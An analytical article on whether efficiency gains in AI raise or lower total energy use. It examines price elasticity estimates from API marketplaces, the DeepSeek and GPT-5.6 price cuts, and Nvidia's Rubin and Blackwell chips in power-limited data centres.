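The 50 Wh figure is only a rough guide to how much energy companies' agents use. It comes from AI Energy Score, a project that tests models on standard hardware. Elsworth and colleagues point out that the project processes one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many together and so probably needs less energy for each. The text figures come from the same tests, so the ratio between them and the 50 Wh is more reliable than either number. Agents that work for hours would need far more than six calls.

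Nobody has published how many agent tasks people run. In *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, Natalie Kauf (2026) infers a surge in agents and other new uses from the scale of investment and projected electricity demand, reasoning that text alone could not use so much electricity. Ritchie similarly calculates that even 10 billion text queries a day in 2025, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would have used 3.65 TWh over the year, about 2 per cent of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used. She thinks the most plausible explanation for the rest is AI working in the background, in search summaries, advertising, content moderation and translation.

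That seems more likely than agents to explain much of the increase in Google's electricity use in 2025. At 100 Wh per task, Google would have needed about 320 million extra agent tasks a day to use another 11.8 TWh. That would mean more than 13 million people each running 24 tasks on Google's agents every day of the year.

### Did efficiency feed the growth?

One reading of Google's record is that cheaper computing made the growth possible. At its 2019 efficiency, Google would have needed more than 180 TWh to deliver its 2024 computing, six times what it used and well over a third of what all the world's data centres use. Google is very unlikely to have built and paid for that much capacity, so some of the 15-fold growth must have depended on efficiency, a rebound effect. The savings in chip time also make it affordable to put AI summaries into a free search engine or to let a model reason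 at length before it answers.

Kate Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, writes in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that the company's carbon footprint in 2025 would have been five times larger without better hardware, better software and clean energy. Google gets that figure by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it took no action. The difference is a real saving only if customers would have wanted, and Google would have supplied, the same amount of computing at a much higher cost. The figure also combines efficiency gains with purchases of clean power, so it does not show how much electricity Google saved.

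The other reading is that competition with other AI companies, new models to train and more cloud customers would have pushed up Google's electricity use however much energy each prompt used. Its data centres' electricity use rose by 17 per cent in 2023, before the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt. Data centres take several years to build, so Google must have planned many of the buildings it filled in 2025 before it made those gains. Growth can also make a service more efficient, because with more users it can process more prompts together and leave fewer machines idle.

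The two readings can both be partly true. If Google's computing would have grown fivefold between 2019 and 2024 without the efficiency gains, the rebound was about 40 per cent. For backfire, it would have to have grown less than about 2.6-fold without them. That is possible but not obvious for search, email and ordinary cloud services, since demand for them was rising before the AI boom. It is quite plausible for AI, because a chatbot running on 2019 technology might have been too expensive to offer to the public. Backfire is more plausible at Google than it was for the world's data centres in 2010–2018, when it would have required almost no growth in computing without the efficiency gains.

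## DeepSeek and GPT-5.6: what happens to use when AI gets cheaper

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, 96 per cent less than the $60 OpenAI charged for o1. Most of the saving came from V3, the model underlying R1. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also trained it with less precise numbers and compressed the working data it holds in memory while answering. The company put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

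These algorithmic gains save chips, electricity and building space together, so investors concluded that the world would need less of all three. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Shares in Vistra and Constellation Energy, power companies that had hoped to sell to data centres, fell further, by 28 per cent and 21 per cent.

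Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied on social media with "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that use of AI would skyrocket as it became more efficient and accessible. Microsoft sells cloud computing, so he had a commercial interest in saying so. His prediction is also weaker than the paradox, because AI use can skyrocket while total energy use falls. If R1 had cut the energy per task by as much as the price, AI use would have had to grow more than 25-fold before total energy use rose.

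### What followed in spending

Within two weeks of the sell-off, Alphabet said it would invest about $75 billion in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024. Amazon said it would invest about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Most of the money was for data centres and the equipment in them. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, puts Amazon's 2026 plan at $220 billion and quotes its chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that even this would not meet demand in 2026 and probably not in 2027.

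The order of events fits Nadella's prediction, but other causes explain it just as well. On 3 January, before R1 came out, Microsoft announced $80 billion of data-centre spending for its financial year, and Meta announced up to $65 billion three days before the sell-off. Companies that already had more customers than they could serve would have kept building regardless of DeepSeek. The most capable models also became more expensive. Tunguz notes that the price of Google's flagship Gemini rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations, so some of the money came from customers who paid more for better models.

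Comparisons of price and use across the whole market have the same problem. Fortune (2026) reports that the price of a token has fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on language models doubled in roughly the six months to June 2026. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". Fortune also cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens rose by 450 per cent.

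If the lower price caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand (the percentage rise in use for a 1 per cent fall in price) would be about 2.5, far above the threshold of 1 for backfire. But an elasticity of 0.5 also fits the figures if the lower price caused only a 1.4-fold rise in tokens, and better models, new users and other factors caused a further 3.9-fold rise. To separate these causes, researchers need prices that change while the product stays the same.

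### The same model from different sellers

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-source model, so many companies sell access to the same one at different prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used these differences to estimate elasticities. Their data came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from hundreds of models through one connection. They compared each seller's daily tokens with its price, its speed and the length of text it accepts, in 32,539 observations from 2025:

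| What the comparison holds constant | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The date | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| The date and the model | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on that particular day, and each seller's usual sales of that model | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The estimate in the top row is too low because better models cost more and also sell more, which hides part of the response to price. Holding the model constant removes that bias. The estimate in the bottom row, which Demirer and colleagues prefer, also adjusts for sellers that are permanently more popular and for days when everyone wants a particular model. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity may not exceed 1 even for a single seller.

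The whole market's price elasticity must be lower than a single company's. Suppose ten companies host the same model and each sells 100 million tokens a day. One cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 111 million, an elasticity of 1.1. If 9 million of the extra tokens came from the other nine companies, total sales rose by only 2 million. If all ten cut their prices by 10 per cent, customers gain nothing by switching, so each company sells about 2 per cent more, and the market's elasticity is 0.2.

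An efficiency gain that spreads through the industry is like the second case, because it lowers everyone's costs. Demirer and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as evidence against backfire in the short run.

Even as a measure of how one seller's demand responds to price, 1.1 is oddly low, because the sellers offer identical models. Large price differences persist between them. Some customers pay for speed or reliability, and many probably don't check prices every day. Demirer and colleagues also warn that OpenRouter's software chooses a seller for customers who don't name one, and takes price into account. Some of the measured sensitivity to price therefore comes from the software rather than the customers.

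*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper at New York University, uses another method on the same marketplace. Because prices of individual models hardly moved between August 2025 and February 2026, Lisk grouped models by company and price class (Google's cheaper models, for example) and estimated the elasticity for each group. The average was 0.78.

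It rises to 1.10 if Lisk assumes that the whole market is 1.5 times the use seen on OpenRouter rather than twice. Lisk's main estimates also imply that use would rise by only about 0.1 per cent if every price on the platform fell by 1 per cent. But this result depends on the assumption that the market is twice observed use in every week, so the method cannot measure how the total market responds to price.

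OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) puts the platform's share of global AI use at around 2 per cent, and notes that businesses go there to compare prices and move simple work to cheaper models. Programming accounts for nearly half of the platform's recent use. Ordinary companies seem slower to switch models. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the firms buying AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud used a single model in a given month, and that most of the others relied on one model for over 90 per cent of their use.

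There may be no estimate of how use changes when AI computing as a whole, as opposed to tokens, gets cheaper. Hull and Sattath wrote in November 2026 that they knew of none for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that takes up most of an AI chip's time.

### What short-run estimates miss

If companies need months to decide what to do with AI, a price cut has little effect on use the next day. Demirer and colleagues accept that years of falling prices could raise use far more than their estimates suggest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a 2026 version of the study by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes the applications that turn models into usable products as still in their infancy outside a few industries. The blogger asator reprints the passage in *KI ist anders*. Estimates from 2025 cannot include demand from products that nobody had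 built yet.

New models give a hint of this longer-run response. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after several launches. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took customers almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost the same. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap, and total use grew along with it while other models lost little. This suggests that cheap models attract new work, but total use was already growing quickly, and the researchers had no comparable group of customers without access to the new model.

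Buyers can also spend their savings on better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price paid per token hardly changed during 2025, as developers moved to better models. In January 2025 the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on an index combining eight tests, and by the end of the year from one that scored 0.44. At December 2025 prices, a model scoring 0.44 cost roughly 70 per cent more than one scoring 0.30.

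Counting tokens misses increases in computation per token, which matter for energy use. Suppose a company keeps its budget and number of tokens the same but moves to a model that needs three times as much computation per token. Its demand for tokens looks completely insensitive to price, yet it has used the whole efficiency gain for more computation, a rebound of 100 per cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concludes from the cost of running standard AI tests that larger models and longer reasoning have offset, and sometimes more than offset, the fall in unit prices.

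Buyers don't always trade up, however. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. American firms on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. The most capable models' share of use fell from 53 to 45 per cent in about a month, as some firms made cheaper models the default for their staff.

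The top 1 per cent of spenders, who provide about 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 per cent in August. Average prices fell by 38 per cent at OpenAI and 22 per cent at Anthropic from the start of August to early September. If prices fell by similar amounts for these firms, they bought roughly 15 to 45 per cent more tokens for less money, an elasticity of about 0.6 to 0.8. One month of data is too little for a firm conclusion, and part of the price fall came from firms choosing cheaper models. But in June, Slok described spending rising as prices fell, and in August these firms' spending fell.

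Budgets could keep the elasticity near 1. Fortune mentions a company that capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee. An employee who always reaches the cap buys twice as many tokens when the price halves, an elasticity of 1.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts of July and August 2026

The largest price change that anyone has measured came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July in three sizes: Sol, the most capable, Terra in the middle and Luna, the cheapest. On 27 July OpenRouter began selling Terra and Luna at half price, and three days later OpenAI cut its own list prices, by 80 per cent for Luna and 20 per cent for Terra. The two discounts together made Luna 90 per cent cheaper and Terra 60 per cent cheaper until OpenRouter's offer ended on 14 August. Sol stayed at full price, so it served as a comparison. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* gives the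 change in average daily tokens from the period before the discounts, and the elasticities follow from it:

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut from 30 July | 90% | 60% | none |
| Daily tokens, as a multiple of the earlier average | 13.8 | 5.6 | 1.11 |
| Implied elasticity | 1.14 | 1.88 | |
| Implied elasticity, allowing for Sol's growth | 1.09 | 1.77 | |

The figures would be a little higher if they allowed for the first three days, when both models were only half price. Customers spent about 38 per cent more on Luna and more than twice as much on Terra.

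Price clearly had a strong effect. Sol was as new as the other two models, but its use barely grew while its price stayed the same, then jumped as soon as OpenRouter halved the price on 17 August. Still, these elasticities describe demand for particular models on one platform, and there are good reasons to expect the whole market to respond much less.

Terra and Luna were only 18 days old when the discounts began, so the baseline comes from a period when many developers had not yet tried them. Use also seems to have been growing for reasons other than price. When OpenRouter's offer ended, prices doubled, which at an elasticity of 1.1 would have cut use of Luna by about half. Instead, the two models' combined daily tokens over the next six days were 38 per cent higher than during the discount period. OpenRouter attributed this "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Only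 about 32 per cent of the more than 100,000 customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discounts kept using either model.

The large customers who stayed may have built products around GPT-5.6 during the discount and kept using it when the price went up. If so, a temporary discount can have lasting effects, and the long-run response to price would be larger than a short-run estimate suggests. But these customers may equally have planned to adopt GPT-5.6 anyway, and six days of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

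Much of the growth was also a shift between sellers. Terra and Luna went from 0.7 to 7.8 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Rival companies lost 5.3 percentage points of share, about three quarters of the gain, and OpenAI's other models lost the rest. Shares must add up to 100, so these losses don't prove that each new Luna token replaced a rival's. Most rivals' volumes rose slightly, although Anthropic's did not. But Terra and Luna were so small that the discounts can have raised OpenRouter's total by only about 8 per cent if every extra token was new business, and by less if most of them replaced other tokens.

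This shift between companies is unusual. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports research by Fradkin and coauthors showing that new models rarely draw customers from other companies. But customers who would not switch for a somewhat better model may do so for one that costs 90 per cent less. Rivals also reacted. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that on 10 August Anthropic cancelled a September price rise for its mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet 5. The cancellation gave Anthropic's customers less reason to leave.

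### A price cut larger than the efficiency gain

Tokens are also a poor measure of energy. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the price cuts as savings passed on to customers, and credits better models, better use of its hardware, and software that avoids repeating work. It gives figures for only two of the improvements, both made with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol rewrote some of the low-level code that runs on the chips, which helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 per cent, and ran experiments that raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15 per cent.

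Even if the two gains do not overlap, they lower the cost of a token by only about 30 per cent, while Luna's price fell by 80 per cent. The rest of the cut may come from improvements that OpenAI did not quantify, or from a smaller profit margin. An excerpt from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article, reprinted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, lists three causes of falling AI prices: models that need less computation, better hardware and serving software, and competition. Competition can lower the price without saving any electricity. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that prices fell in 2026 partly because AI companies were forced to cut them.

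An elasticity of 1 is the threshold for backfire only when price and energy per token fall in the same proportion. Suppose the price of Luna falls by 80 per cent and its energy per token by 30 per cent. Luna's total energy use then rises if the elasticity is above about 0.22, because customers respond to the whole price cut while the electricity saving is much smaller:

| Elasticity | Luna tokens after an 80% price cut | Energy if energy per token also falls 80% | Energy if energy per token falls 30% |
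|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 times | 28% of the old level | 97% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 45% | 157% |
| 1.0 | 5 times | 100% | 350% |
| 1.14 | 6.3 times | 125% | 438% |

In the right-hand column, most of the rise would come from the lower margin rather than the efficiency gain, so that part would not count as rebound, though the extra electricity would still be used. A company that sells below its costs to win customers can increase energy use without any technical progress, and it can raise prices again later.

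The table covers only Luna, and a developer who moves a job there from a larger model may use less electricity. OpenAI says Luna performs about as well as the best models of a year earlier at roughly 6 per cent of the cost per task. Customers who used it for last year's work would probably save energy, while those who gave it work they could not previously afford to automate would add to total energy use. OpenRouter's figures do not show how customers used the tokens.

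### A simulated paradox

The strongest claim for backfire in AI comes from a theoretical model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* describes a "structural Jevons paradox", in which cheaper tokens lead companies to redesign their software. As prices fall, a company can afford to replace one short request per task with an agent that reasons at length, reads more documents and uses other tools. Each task then takes many more tokens, so demand for computing can grow even if the number of tasks does not.

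The paper splits the elasticity into two parts: the extra services companies sell when tokens are cheaper, and the extra tokens they use for each service. Suppose a 1 per cent price fall leads companies to sell 0.3 per cent more services, and making their software 1 per cent more complex takes 0.8 per cent more tokens per service. Complexity must rise by more than 0.875 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price for the elasticity to exceed 1. The paper proves that cheaper tokens raise total spending on them (backfire) if companies respond this strongly, but it doesn't prove that they do.

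The paper estimates the size of the response by simulating four AI companies and 50 firms that build products on their models. Competition between the four companies sets the price of tokens at every step. Five years into the 20-year run, the paper halves that price to represent an efficiency breakthrough. The firms immediately increase reasoning depth by 45 per cent, memory by 38 per cent and tool use by 25 per cent, and the paper reports an elasticity of 1.42.

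The 1.42 follows from the paper's settings, and the paper uses no data on what real firms did after a price cut. It sets the most complex software to use ten times as many tokens as the simplest. The response depends on how much a firm gains from complexity, but the list of baseline settings gives no value for this. The paper also reports 500 runs with randomly changed settings, but these vary the competition between AI companies and track market concentration, so they do not test the 1.42.

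Even the meaning of 1.42 is unclear. The paper calls it an arc elasticity, which economists normally calculate from the midpoints between old and new values. On that definition, use rises 2.8-fold when the price halves, and spending rises by 40 per cent. But the paper's formula is a plain ratio of percentage changes. On that formula there would be no paradox, because use rises by only 71 per cent and spending falls by 14 per cent.

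The simulation assumes that firms will redesign their software when tokens get cheaper, and calculates the effects. The mechanism is plausible, and researchers could test it by recording how many tokens firms use per task before and after a price cut. The paper also assumes that energy and labour are in elastic supply, so its AI companies never wait for a grid connection or an electrician.

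## New chips in a fixed power supply: Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin

A data centre with a 100-megawatt (MW) grid connection cannot draw more power when better chips come out, but its operator can get more computing from the same supply. Nvidia markets its new chips on this basis. Its Rubin chips, which reached cloud companies in mid-2026, produce up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. Nvidia also says that Blackwell produces up to 50 times as many as the older Hopper chips. At Epoch AI's trend of about 40 per cent a year, hardware efficiency would rise only 1.7-fold in the roughly 18 months between Blackwell's arrival in data centres and Rubin's.

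### What the tenfold claim compares

Nvidia sells Blackwell and Rubin mainly as racks of 72 linked chips. Blackwell racks come in an original version, GB200, and an improved one, GB300. In July 2026 CoreWeave, a cloud company, published the first measurements from a Rubin rack. Running DeepSeek's R1 model, the rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack that answered each user at the same speed.

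But the GB200 figures dated from 2025, and engineers had since made Blackwell's software much faster. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) compared CoreWeave's Rubin results, which they had not verified, with those of a GB300 rack running July 2026 software. Rubin's lead was about twofold at up to 100 tokens a second per user, about fourfold near 200 and 5.4-fold at 300. The last figure is so high because GB300 can barely reach that speed.

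A chip is most efficient when it answers many users at once, but each user then gets a slower answer. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares this to the choice between a bus, which carries each passenger cheaply but slowly, and a racing car, which is fast but has room for only one or two. In results from the industry benchmark MLPerf, published on Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, a Rubin rack running R1 produced 1.18 million tokens a second when each user could wait 80 milliseconds per token, and 0.65 million when the limit was 15 milliseconds.

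On MLPerf's tests of R1 and of Qwen3-VL, a model that reads images, a Rubin rack did 1.75 to 3.7 times as much work as a GB300 rack. Nvidia rates a Rubin rack at up to 227 kW, while *Why Vera Rubin Changes Everything About Cooling*, an engineering blog post by Manish AI, puts a GB300 rack at 142 kW. By these figures, Rubin uses 1.6 times as much power and does 1.1 to 2.3 times as much work per watt. The results do not include the power the racks drew, so the gain per watt could be larger if Rubin ran below its rating.

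Nvidia's later *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports a larger, 30-fold lead over GB300 in work per watt, measured on recorded sessions of AI agents writing code, where each request includes a long history of earlier steps. Nvidia gives that figure only for 160 tokens a second per user, and SemiAnalysis, the research firm that designed the test, had not yet reviewed it. GB300 may be close to its limit at that speed, as it was at 300 tokens a second with R1.

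Nvidia projects that training on Rubin will need a quarter as many chips as training on GB200. S&P Global (2026) reports that each Rubin chip draws up to 2.3 kW, about twice as much as a Blackwell chip, so the power needed for training would fall by about half.

| Source | Older system | Test | Rubin's gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | GB200, 2025 software | R1, about 150 tokens/s per user | 10 |
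| Ibarra and colleagues | GB300, July 2026 software | R1, up to 100 tokens/s per user | about 2 |
| Ibarra and colleagues | GB300, July 2026 software | R1, near 200 tokens/s per user | about 4 |
| MLPerf results divided by rated power | GB300 | R1 and Qwen3-VL | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| Nvidia | GB300 | Coding agents, 160 tokens/s per user | up to 30 |
| Nvidia, projection | GB200 | Training a very large model | about 2 |

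How much an operator gains from moving to Rubin depends on the speed its customers pay for. Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to R1 served it at around 35 tokens a second per user. Ibarra and colleagues note that 150 tokens a second is about 50 per cent faster than the premium "fast mode" of leading models. So the gain for ordinary services is probably closer to twofold than tenfold, while operators who sell fast responses or long agent sessions gain more.

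### Why tokens per watt outrun computation per watt

Epoch AI's trend, from Rahman (2024), *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, tracks 16-bit calculations per watt, a narrower measure than tokens. On this measure, the leading chips doubled their efficiency every two years. Newer chips gain most of their speed by using shorter, less precise numbers. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin at about 1.6 times GB200's rate for 16-bit calculations but about 3.5 times for 4-bit and 8-bit ones. Rubin uses twice the power per chip, so at full power its 16-bit calculations per watt are about a fifth lower than GB200's, while its 4-bit and 8-bit calculations per watt are about 75 per cent higher. Over a year and a half, the 75 per cent gain works out to about 45 per cent a year, close to Epoch AI's trend.

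The rest of the gain comes from parts of the system that a count of calculations leaves out. To write each token, a chip reads a large amount of data from memory but does little arithmetic with it, so faster memory often helps more than faster calculation. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin reads its memory 2.8 times as fast as GB300. Rubin can also store a model's parameters in about 3.1 bits each instead of just over 4, so it moves less data.

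Links between chips also affect output. Patel and colleagues compared Blackwell chips in a 72-chip GB200 rack with those in ordinary eight-chip servers. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage almost disappeared because the work was small enough for a single server.

Comparisons between chips can include gains from software. Nvidia reports that GB300 racks produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens on one MLPerf test as they had six months earlier, with the same equipment and power. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* gives a further gain of up to 1.6-fold in the next round. Operators get these improvements without replacing their chips, but comparing Rubin with last year's Blackwell results counts them as gains from the new chip.

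### Where the other 60 per cent of the power goes

A chip's efficiency also covers less than half of what a site draws. Epoch AI estimates the power of an AI data centre at its busiest, mainly from specifications for GB200 systems:

| Use | Watts for each watt of AI chip | Share of site power |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.00 | 41% |
| Rest of the servers (ordinary processors, links between chips) | 0.53 | 22% |
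| Network switches and management machines | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, power conversion, lighting | 0.70 | 29% |
| Total | 2.44 | |

The last row of uses corresponds to a PUE of 1.4, much higher than the 1.14 in Epoch AI's cost model because it describes the peak instead of the yearly average. At 1.14 the chips' share would be about 50 per cent, the lower end of the 50 to 60 per cent that Ritchie cites for the energy used by the largest data centres. The grid connection has to cover the peak, so the 41 per cent share applies when the power supply is fixed.

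If the chips alone needed half as much power for the same work, the site's power draw would fall by only about 20 per cent. Nvidia therefore tries to cut the overhead as well. It gives a PUE of about 1.25 for Blackwell systems and 1.1 for Rubin, whose cooling water can be as warm as 45°C. At a 100 MW site, the lower PUE would raise the power available for computing equipment from 80 to 91 MW.

The saving depends on the building and the climate. Nvidia says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year. Ibarra and colleagues assume the same PUE for both generations because most data centres have to house many kinds of equipment.

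### A 100 MW site before and after

*DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, from the server maker Supermicro, fits 16 Rubin racks into every 5 MW. A 100 MW site would therefore hold 320 racks, with about 23,000 chips. At 227 kW each, the racks would use about 73 MW, leaving the rest for networking, storage and cooling. The same 73 MW would power about 510 GB300 racks.

Suppose the operator replaces all the GB300 racks with Rubin and gets twice the computing per megawatt, as in the comparison at ordinary speeds. The result depends on whether it has customers waiting:

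| | GB300 | Rubin, customers waiting | Rubin, no new customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks in use | about 510 | 320 | 160 |
| Computing sold (GB300 = 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Power drawn | 100 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW |
| Energy in a year at that draw | 876 GWh | 876 GWh | 438 GWh |
| Rebound | | 100% | 0% |

With customers waiting, the operator is limited by its power supply, so it saves none of the expected 438 GWh, whatever the price elasticity. A tenfold efficiency gain would leave annual energy use at 876 GWh and provide ten times the computing. Real sites average less than full load, but if that average stayed the same, so would annual energy use.

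The rebound could be lower if demand ran out, but early customers do not seem to expect that. CoreWeave says Rubin would let its customers run more work on the same power or the same work on much less. The three customers it cites all plan to use the gain for more computing: a security company would protect more devices, a coding company would let its agents work longer, and a search company would serve more users. But CoreWeave chose these examples for a sales announcement, so they are weak evidence about customers in general.

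An operator can also fit in more chips by running each one below its maximum power. Nvidia fits 40,000 Rubin chips into a 100 MW site, 74 per cent more than in Supermicro's plan. That leaves 2.5 kW per chip for everything on the site, while the rack's rating alone is 3.2 kW per chip. Nvidia lowers the chips' power settings, uses warm-water cooling, and has software shift unused power between racks. Chips do more work per watt at lower power, so the site's total output rises even though each chip slows down. However, the operator has to buy and install many more chips, and Nvidia says that operators of existing sites need to check their cooling, networks and floor space first.

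### What a megawatt is worth

Operators will compete harder for grid connections if efficiency makes each megawatt more profitable. But if the price of computing falls far enough when every operator upgrades, each megawatt will become less profitable and they will compete less.

Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, and assume that it is the same at every price. Customers then buy an amount of computing proportional to price^(−ε). Turned round, the price at which operators can sell all their computing is proportional to computing^(−1/ε). Revenue is price times computing, so

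revenue ∝ computing^(1 − 1/ε)

Computing equals efficiency times power. If total power is fixed,

change in revenue per megawatt = (efficiency gain)^(1 − 1/ε)

For a doubling of efficiency, this gives:

| Elasticity ε | Price of computing | Computing per megawatt | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times | 2 times | 0.50 times |
| 1 | 0.50 times | 2 times | 1.00 times |
| 1.5 | 0.63 times | 2 times | 1.26 times |

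At an elasticity of 0.5, operators have to cut the price by three quarters to sell twice the computing. Revenue per megawatt halves, and efficiency eases the competition for power. At 1.5, a much smaller price cut is enough, revenue per megawatt rises by 26 per cent, and the competition intensifies. Elasticities of 0.8 and 1.1, roughly the results of the two OpenRouter studies, would change revenue per megawatt by −16 and +7 per cent. The whole market's elasticity is probably lower than a single seller's, which suggests that efficiency eases the competition.

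A single operator that upgrades before its competitors, however, doubles its revenue per megawatt, because the market price hardly moves. Nvidia's promise of "5x or more revenue for the same power" could come true in this situation. Once everyone has upgraded, an operator that kept its old chips earns only 0.25, 0.5 or 0.63 times its former revenue per megawatt, depending on the elasticity of demand. Each operator therefore has a strong reason to buy the new chips even when the industry as a whole gains nothing from them.

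computeheatrate (2026), in *The Efficiency Trap*, argues that better chips always make operators willing to pay more for electricity. The article estimates that a megawatt-hour earns up to $74,000 on Blackwell and up to $229,000 on Rubin. These are upper limits for the most valuable work. A gigawatt that earned $74,000 per megawatt-hour all year would take in about $650 billion.

The jump to $229,000 also assumes that the price of tokens stays the same when the supply triples. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, the same efficiency gain would raise the figure from $74,000 to about $108,000. With an elasticity of 1, the figure would stay at $74,000, and with 0.5 it would fall to about $24,000.

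The article has a better argument about chips that operators already own. The argument is that an idle chip still loses value, at an estimated $13 an hour, while the electricity to run it would cost only $1.15 an hour even at an extreme $500 per megawatt-hour. The $13 looks too high, since the article's own price for a Rubin rack works out at about $1.60 to $2.70 per chip per hour over five years. Even so, electricity would usually cost less than the chip, so an operator with paying customers would keep running at almost any power price.

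### What the calculation leaves out

Revenue has to cover the chips as well as the power. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour, against $2.36 for GB300. They find that Rubin's lead in cost per token is a little smaller than its lead in tokens per megawatt, so a megawatt of Rubin must cost somewhat more to equip and run.

Suppose a megawatt earns $10 million a year and everything except electricity costs $7.9 million, in line with Epoch AI's cost model. The operator could pay up to $2.1 million for power. If new chips raise the other costs by 10 per cent, to $8.7 million, and the elasticity is 1, revenue stays at $10 million. The operator could then pay only $1.3 million for power. On these numbers, efficiency raises the value of power only if the elasticity is above about 1.12, slightly more than the threshold in the simple formula.

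The formula also assumes that demand is constant. If customers would buy more computing at the same price each year, the price falls less. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 41 per cent rise in demand is enough to keep revenue per megawatt level when efficiency doubles. AI demand has been growing much faster than that, so competition for power can intensify even when efficiency gains would otherwise reduce it.

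Training does not fit the formula well either, because companies that train their own models do not sell that computing at a market price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Ostrovsky estimates that the power needed has roughly doubled each year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4 of the difference, and longer training runs and other changes account for the rest. Companies used these gains to train larger models and still drew more power.

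### How fast the need for power grows

Across the industry, new chips need additional electricity because the computing power sold grows faster than computation per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If computation per watt grows 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power needed for newly sold chips grows by 2.5 ÷ 1.4, or about 1.8-fold a year.

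Suppose the chips sold in one year need 10 GW. At these rates, chips sold the next year would need 18 GW, and those sold the year after would need 32 GW. Without any efficiency gain, the same computing would need 25 GW and then 63 GW. Efficiency would save 31 GW in the third year, but new chips would still need more than three times as much power as in the first. Even if efficiency doubled every year, the power needed for new chips would grow by 25 per cent a year.

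This calculation treats the growth in computing as given, although cheaper computing probably caused some of it. It also combines two series that may measure computing differently, since newer chips improve much more on number formats shorter than 16 bits than on 16-bit ones. The IEA's estimates also show electricity use rising, with AI-focused data centres using 50 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024. That is less than the calculated 1.8-fold increase, probably because chips take time to install and do not always run at full load.

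Power for new chips is also growing about as fast as spending on them. Epoch AI finds that the computing a dollar buys rises 49 per cent a year, so spending on chips must grow about 1.7-fold a year to keep up with sales. It estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. To include the equipment around the chips, it multiplied their rated power of about 12 GW by 2.5.

### Fitting dense racks into old halls

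Operators often cannot put new chips where the old ones stood, although the 100 MW example assumes they can. The IEA estimates that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. By then a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

S&P Global reports that racks used to draw 5 to 15 kW and now draw more than 100 kW. It puts a full Rubin rack at 350 to 600 kW, well above Nvidia's 227 kW. *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide by the server maker 2CRSi, gives about 190 to 230 kW, so Nvidia's figure seems more reliable.

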